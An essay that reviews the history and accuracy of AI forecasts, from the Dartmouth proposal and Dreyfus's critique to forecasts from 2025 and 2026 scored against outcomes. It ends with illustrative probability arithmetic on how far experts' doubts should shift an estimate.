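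Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that need only hard work, which they call grind, from goals that need a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody can schedule an insight. The paper asked, for example, how anyone could predict when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later, in November 2026. If machines can produce new ideas in large numbers, some insights may come to depend on computing power, which is easier to forecast.

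### The Dartmouth proposal and an outsider

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College studying what they named artificial intelligence. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organizers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these tasks in one summer. They had designed computers and worked out some of the theory behind them, and their proposal divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its day, but the tasks were still unfinished almost sixty years later.

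That verdict is a little harsh, because Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the workshop a program that proved theorems in logic, which was arguably a significant advance. But the organizers underestimated how much would be left to do. They could describe some features of language and concepts formally, and they assumed the rest would follow.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, was a much better guide to the next few decades. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He saw a similar pattern across AI: early success on easy cases, a bold forecast, then unexpected difficulty. In 1957, for example, Simon had predicted that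 a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 the program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice.

Dreyfus used a chess player's account of choosing a move to explain the difficulty. The player first notices that an opponent's rook is undefended. People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking every piece and all its possible defenders. Dreyfus argued that a vague awareness of the whole board lets a player "zero in" on the promising part before "counting out" possible moves one by one. Programs could only count out, and in chess the number of possibilities grows too fast for that to work.

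He thought everyday problems were worse. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. A program can't examine every such fact, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Language poses a similar problem, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. A program that must settle every ambiguity before it can settle any of them will never settle one.

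From this he worked out what digital computers could and could not do:

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His view in 1965 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right |
| Simple formal problems | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong: machines beat the best players and prove major theorems |
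| Informal activities | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Wrong: neural networks do all of these on digital computers |

Armstrong and colleagues still call Dreyfus's paper prescient, because he was right about the programs of his time and mostly for the right reasons. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that he expected the paper to be weak but was impressed by it.

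Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his doubts from those programs to digital computers in general. He granted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but thought this impractical because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. He did not foresee that a computer could learn what to notice. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using a neural network to judge which moves deserved attention. It examined about 80,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 70 million. Its method was very close to what Dreyfus called zeroing in and then counting out. Geoffrey Hinton described a similar result with language in a 2018 lecture quoted in Fortune (2026). He said that systems worked much better when people built in no linguistic knowledge, and that the systems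 acquired plenty of it anyway.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. The criticism was fair, but Papert didn't have an algorithm for ordinary language either, and nobody found a good one for about fifty years.

Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously, as doubting only computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. Some passages support this reading, but Dreyfus also wrote that machines for informal activities "could not be digital computers". He correctly saw the limits of 1960s programming but mistakenly attributed them to digital computers themselves.

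Dreyfus's success doesn't show that outsiders are better judges than specialists. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in a 1961 book that relied on Gödel's theorem, and Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organizers, had said by 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single part did an easily described job, which is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus quoted the remark in 1965 and drew on it when he called for research on non-digital machines, so some of his foresight came from a specialist.

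### Optimists' errors and doubters' errors

The best-known optimistic forecast is Simon's statement that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. He thinks it is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, so the forecast is about as bold as it sounds. If a machine were twice as good as a person at digging and a hundred times as good at accounts, it would make sense to give the machine the accounts and leave the digging to the person.

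Minsky's most famous forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, may not be his. *Life* magazine attributed it to him in 1970. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had other errors, including the name "Ronald Turing". But in 1967 he had written that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

| Claim | Date given | What happened |
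|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | By 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | By 1980 | Not yet true in 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI will be substantially solved | Within a generation | Not true by the late 1990s |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: machines alone will not match the average qualified translator | Never | Matched for news and other common texts by the early 2020s |
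| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers will not recognize varied patterns | Never | Neural networks did it well from about 2012 |
| LeCun, 2022: language models will not learn what happens to things on a table when it moves | Never | They were answering such questions by 2023 |

The optimists expected results decades too early, and the doubters were wrong about what was possible. Which error mattered more depended on how far ahead someone was planning. A company deciding in 1965 what to build over the next ten years would have done much better to listen to Dreyfus than to Simon. Doubts like Dreyfus's and Bar-Hillel's remained good practical advice for about half a century, but LeCun's claim about tables held up for about a year.

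### Forecasts of the past eighteen months

Todd, who writes about AI and forecasting, compared predictions by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company heads slightly overestimated it.

| Who | Forecast | Outcome |
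|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI will solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI will complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
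| Todd | AI will score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI will score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Company heads | Various advances will come within six months | Most took six to 18 months |

The researchers made the largest error, about 28 years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

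Todd partly blames a habit of assuming that test scores rise in a straight line. When a model's score doubles from 2 to 4 percent, a few more doublings would take it past 50 percent, but someone who sees only a gain of two points will expect far less.

These results are less independent than they look, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and a forecaster who missed that would have guessed too low on nearly every question. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

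Some optimists predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. They found that measured progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they predicted, and later raised this figure to 75 percent. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in another 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. Half of them expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about AI progress than most of the people Todd scored.

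Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that models could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. Todd's comparison is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that they underestimated its ability to do ordinary work.

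Armstrong and colleagues recommended breaking a forecast into parts, and Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020. She estimated how much computation AGI would need and how quickly companies would reach that amount. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions were right but that her answer, the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. Nobody can be sure of that until AGI arrives, but her estimate already looks wrong.

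### Why lists of failures mislead

Either side can look wrong, depending on which predictions are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By August it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will contain more failures than a typical set. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania points instead to the many things AI has done that people said it would never do.

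The second kind of list has a flaw that better research can't fix. A machine can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but nothing can confirm it. If specialists made 100 such claims and machines have refuted 30, a list of settled claims would show 30 failures and no successes, although the other 70 claims still stand.

Collections of past predictions rarely include opinions that researchers did not publicize. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications did not predict how fast the field would advance, and cautious researchers had less reason to write about it than Simon or Minsky did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent thought adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. Even the collections that look systematic draw on a narrow range of people. In one set of 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70 percent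 came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, or people who had answered one blogger's questions.

### Changing what counts as intelligence

Believers in AI complain that as soon as a machine does something, critics decide it never required intelligence. People call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked around 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In an early example of the effect, when programs began to imitate how bankers chose investments, Dreyfus wrote that this only showed the work was simple enough to reduce to rules.

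If someone says that machines can't do a task and a machine then does it, the doubt was wrong, whatever the person now says about intelligence. But changing one's mind about what a task requires can be reasonable. Some optimistic early AI researchers, like the critics, overestimated what chess required, and believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else, so the critics who then said that chess did not need general intelligence were right.

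Believers can also change their standards. The early AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon.

Someone who has named five tasks as the real test of intelligence, and seen machines do all five, is probably bad at picking tasks that are hard for machines. That is a reason for forecasters to give less weight to the person's choice of a sixth task, but it does not show that a machine will be able to do that task.

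### Who gains from a claim

Both doubters and optimists have had money at stake. In the 1980s the AI researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when funding was scarce, his colleagues had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Today LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe in language models.

It is not always clear which claims serve the speaker's interest. In 2026 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of those two companies, both softened their earlier warnings that AI would destroy jobs. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Altman also admitted that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline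 Wrong*. The admission may still have served his interest, since he was talking about how slowly the economy changes rather than what AI can do, and a less frightening message may suit a company that is trying to win over the public.

When people have a stake in a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, because they would probably have made the claim whether or not it was true. The claim may still be true, and their stake has no effect on a proof or a test that others can check. LeCun's doubts deserve a little more weight because he held them before he had a company to promote, but his formula for compounding errors is flawed regardless of who pays him.

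### How far a doubt should move a forecast

All the numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that current methods have a ceiling below some goal. Suppose also that specialists voice serious doubts 90 percent of the time when there is a ceiling, and 50 percent of the time when there isn't. In 1,000 such cases:

| | Ceiling | No ceiling | Total |
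|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists voice doubts | 270 | 350 | 620 |
| They don't | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 620 cases with doubts, 270, or about 44 percent, have a ceiling. The doubts should therefore raise the forecaster's estimate from 30 to 44 percent, so a ceiling is still less likely than not. If specialists had voiced no doubts, the estimate should have fallen to 8 percent.

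How much a doubt should change an estimate depends on how much more often people voice it when it is true. In a field as large as AI, somebody doubts almost everything. If at least one specialist would object in 99 percent of cases with a ceiling and 95 percent of cases without one, an objection raises the estimated chance of a ceiling only from 30 to 31 percent. "Some experts doubt it" is therefore almost no evidence of one. A result that researchers would find 90 percent of the time with a ceiling, and only 5 percent of the time without one, would raise the same 30 percent estimate to 89 percent.

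Additional doubters add less evidence than one might expect. A second doubt as informative as the one in the table would raise the estimate from 44 to 58 percent if the second specialist had reached it independently. If the second specialist had merely read the first one's paper and agreed, the estimate should hardly change.

### When one route fails

A ceiling on one method does not stop researchers from using another. Suppose there are three routes to a goal, such as language models that reason, world models learned from video, and hybrids of neural networks and conventional programs. If each has a 40 percent chance of being a dead end and the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

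0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent

But the routes may share a weakness, such as needing more computing power than anyone can afford. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a problem that blocks all three, and that without it each route independently has a 25 percent chance of failing. Each route still has a 40 percent chance of failing overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but the chance that all three fail is now about 21 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25<sup>3</sup>). If they always failed together, that chance would be 40 percent.

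LeCun, Marcus and Sutton all doubt language models, but each recommends a different replacement. Their doubts are evidence against one approach rather than against computers in general. Arguing that machines will never reach a goal requires a reason why every approach would fail, and such reasons are much rarer.

### A wider forecast or a later one

Someone who does not know how hard the remaining problems in AI are should allow that they may be easier than they look, though people often treat such uncertainty as a reason to expect AI later. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. If he had been less sure and used a factor of three, the range would have been about 7 to 60 years. The middle estimate would still have been 20, but both an early and a late arrival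 would have become more likely.

The average moves later because a date can be only a few years earlier but many decades later. If the low, middle and high figures are equally likely, the average rises from 21 years to 29. That matters to someone adding up the costs of waiting, such as a pension fund. For someone preparing for an early arrival, the fall in the low figure from 13 years to 7 matters more.

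A doubt justifies a later middle estimate when it identifies time-consuming work that the forecast left out. Brooks's doubt about robot hands is partly of this kind, since somebody may have to invent good touch sensors and collect years of data from them. Suppose a goal is 10 years away if current methods have no ceiling and 25 years away if they do. Raising the chance of a ceiling from 30 to 44 percent then moves the average date about two years later. But a forecaster who started from specialists' own dates should not make that adjustment, because those dates already reflect the specialists' doubts.
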